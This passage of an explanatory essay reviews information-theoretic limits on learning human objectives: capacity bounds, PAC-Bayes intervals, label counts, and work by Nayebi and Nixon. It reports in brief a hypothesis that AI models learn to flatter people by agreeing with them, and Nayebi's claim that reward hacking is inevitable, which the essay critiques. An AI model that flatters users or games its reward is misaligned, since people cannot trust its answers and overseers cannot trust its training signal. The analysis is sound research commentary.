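With the flat-hunter's 1,024 lists and one answer at $C = 0.531$ and $L = 1$, the risk is at least 85%. The formula doesn't include the number of labels in the training data, so the paper concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the risk below this bound while $M$ and $C$ stay the same.

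This is true in the paper's model, because each label there concerns a new target, independent of all the others. A million answers from other tenants may show the website which lists are common, but not which list this woman has. If her own answers all concern the same list, they can carry up to $nC$ bits about it, and the bound becomes

$$\text{risk} \ge L\left(1 - \frac{nC+1}{\log_2 M}\right).$$

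The minimum risk drops from 85% to 37% with ten answers and to zero with 17. Since the halving strategy needs only slightly more answers than the minimum, more labels can bring the risk below the original bound when they all depend on the same fixed objective.

The original version fits services that get only one piece of feedback about each wish, such as a chatbot that receives one click from an anonymous visitor. Clicks from other visitors won't help such a service much, but a richer signal will. To keep the risk at 5% with 1,024 equally likely targets, one signal has to carry at least 8.5 bits. A written message might carry that much, but a yes/no click carries at most one bit.

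The cumulative version fits a person who uses the same assistant for months, or a company whose annotators all apply the same written policy. Much reward learning is only partly cumulative. Labels from thousands of people give a good estimate of what they want in common, but each person's own wishes remain uncertain if she gives only a few answers.

Persistent errors are an exception. If a person forms her judgement once and repeats it, additional labels soon stop helping, even for a single objective. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes an independent judgement for each label.

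The paper combines its lower bound with an upper bound to form an "Alignment Performance Interval". The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on how far training has moved the model from its starting point, relative to the number of labels. The paper shows that the expected movement is at most $mC$ plus other terms, where $m$ is the number of labels and $C$ is in nats (1 bit = 0.693 nats).

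Substituting this into the upper bound cancels $m$ and leaves a margin of at least $\sqrt{C/2}$, which doesn't shrink with more data. At 0.531 bits per label, the margin is at least 0.43. Above about 2.9 bits, it exceeds 1, and because the loss can't exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing. Better feedback therefore makes this limit weaker. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound may still be useful if the actual movement is much smaller than $mC$.

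The two bounds also concern the same risk only if the training data come from the same $M$ targets and the developer measures errors by the expected true loss given each label. Computing that loss requires knowing how labels relate to what people want, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

The paper uses the same calculation to propose an explanation for why AI models flatter people. Capacity limits what a model can learn about people's wishes, but the model can keep learning patterns in how they answer. For example, it might learn that people prefer responses that agree with them. This explanation is consistent with observed behaviour, but it remains a hypothesis because the paper includes no experiments.

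### From bits to answers

Suppose a satisfactory objective must contain $B$ bits about the true one, and the learner gets all of them from $n$ answers. By the data processing inequality, the finished objective can't contain more information than the answers did, which is at most $nC$. Therefore

$$n \ge \frac{B}{C}.$$

The following calculation is hypothetical, since nobody has measured $B$ for a real AI system. If annotators answer one question in four wrongly, each answer carries at most 0.189 bits, so the designer needs at least 12.3 million answers to get the 2.33 million bits from the example with an attainability of one in a million. An annotator who gives one answer a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, provides 105,600 answers a year, so this would take about 117 working years.

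A large company could afford that. At an attainability of one in a billion, the same calculation gives 117,000 working years. Since even the rough size of $p_{\text{att}}$ is unknown, we can't tell from the theorem alone whether people can supply enough answers.

### What the learner already knows

The learner doesn't have to get everything from answers. If it starts with $I_0$ bits of information about the objective, the minimum becomes

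$$n \ge \frac{B - I_0}{C}.$$

Suppose a more demanding tenant has 1,000 yes/no priorities. If the website has no prior information about her, her list contains 1,000 bits, and at a 10% error rate the website needs at least 1,884 answers. Now suppose the website has data showing that tenants fall into 16 types, each with a typical list, and that a tenant differs from her type's list on any one priority with a probability of 1%. Identifying her type takes at most 4 bits, and the differences add $1{,}000 \times h(0.01) = 81$ bits. The total is at most 85 bits, which lowers the minimum to 160 answers. Somebody has to collect the data on the 16 types first, but the website can reuse it for every new client.

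A wrong prior increases the number of bits needed. Suppose a website's prior is that nine tenants in ten want a quiet street, but only half of its clients do. The prior gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 for half of the clients and 0.1 for the other half. Becoming certain of a client's preference then takes 1.74 bits on average, compared with 1 bit under a prior that gives both answers equal probability.

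Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing before they collect any comparisons, so $I_0$ may be large. In the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, prior knowledge belongs in the probability distribution of $r^*$. If that distribution describes what an AI believes after learning from this text, assuming independence means that nothing in the text helps the AI generalise from one group of outcomes to another. That is hard to believe, because people often explain in writing why they like or dislike things. Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how many bits training on text saves.

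### Enough bits, badly used

The number of bits is only a minimum, because an objective can contain plenty of information about the true reward and still be dangerous. In the extreme case $\hat r = -r^*$, the objective contains all the information about the true reward, but an AI that maximises it produces the worst outcome it can. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about attainable outcomes, an AI never does worse on average if it replaces $\hat r$ with its best estimate of $r^*$ given $\hat r$. In this case the estimate would be $-\hat r$. To calculate it, though, the AI has to know how the designer's approximation relates to her true wishes, and $\hat r$ alone doesn't provide that information.

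The information collected can also leave out what matters most. The website might learn 990 of the tenant's 1,000 priorities, all about decoration, but not that she uses a wheelchair and needs a lift. It could then recommend a flat she can't enter, despite having 99% of the bits.

### Other costs measured in bits

Two other papers also measure, in bits, how hard it is to get AI systems to do what people want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies how much information one system must send to another that can make fewer distinctions. Their figures can't simply replace $B$, as the table shows.

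| Work | Bits counted | From whom to whom | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marklund and colleagues | Information about the true objective in a fixed approximation | Designer to AI | Once, before the AI acts |
| *The Alignment Bottleneck* | Information about a target in one signal | Person to learner | For every new target |
| Nayebi | Everything said before expectations agree | Among all participants | For every task |
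| Nixon | Messages needed to follow the sender's intentions | More capable to less capable system | At every step |

In Nayebi's model, $N$ participants, some human and some AI, consider $K$ tasks. Each task has $D$ possible states, and a function gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The participants have different beliefs about which state is real. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect values within $\epsilon$ of each other. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes this exchange between Alice and a robot called Rob. Alice states the value she expects. Rob rules out every state in which she would have stated a different value, then replies with his own revised expectation, which helps Alice rule out states too.

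Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method must exchange a number of bits of at least order

$$K N^2 \log\frac1\epsilon.$$

Doubling the number of participants quadruples this cost, while going from one decimal place of precision to two only doubles it. For methods that first establish shared beliefs in a particular way, and in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound is much higher:

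$$K N^2\left(D\nu + \log\frac1\epsilon\right).$$

If a state consists of the answers to 30 yes/no questions, $D$ is over a billion. The term $\nu$ measures how far apart the participants' initial beliefs are. When they start with the same beliefs, $\nu$ is zero and the extra term disappears. Nayebi also cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson that the number of messages two such participants need doesn't depend on $D$. Prior knowledge reduces communication in this model too, provided the participants share it.

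Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a small set. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, so it is exponential only if there are exponentially many tasks. It also applies to worst-case functions, not to values that follow from a few shared principles. The participants can also all agree and still be wrong. They can all evaluate the same functions and can disagree only about the state of the world, so to model an unknown objective, we would have to treat the flat-hunter's wishes as part of that state.

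Nayebi also considers participants with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two participants' beliefs differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that AI systems will always find some way to earn reward without doing what people want. The proof shows that sampling misses rare states, but not that an AI will exploit them. It does support Nayebi's advice to test dangerous situations deliberately instead of sampling all situations evenly.

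In Nixon's model, two systems observe the same events but have different amounts of memory. Each system groups together the histories it can't tell apart. Suppose a letting agent distinguishes eight kinds of heating, while his client only notices whether it works. Each of her two groups contains four of his, so if all eight kinds are equally common, he must send her $\log_2 8 - \log_2 2 = 2$ bits about each flat before she can follow his reasoning. In one of Nixon's simulations, the more capable system distinguished 781 groups of histories and the other 289, which gives a minimum of 1.4 bits per step. Errors fell sharply when the communication rate reached about that level. When some histories were much more common than others, the minimum was up to 19 times lower, because the receiver could predict more of each message.

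The two systems need these 1.4 bits at every step for as long as they work together. Nixon assumes a channel without noise. If each message bit arrived reversed 10% of the time, sending the 1.4 bits would take at least 2.7 transmissions per step. Nixon applies the model to RLHF with the AI as the sender and the human as the receiver, but in RLHF the human sends comparisons to the AI. In that direction the formula gives no positive minimum, because the AI can already make every distinction that the human can. The model therefore measures how hard it is for an AI to make itself understood rather than to learn what a person wants. Nixon calls the conclusions about RLHF qualitative, since nobody can yet count the groups that a person or a large language model distinguishes.
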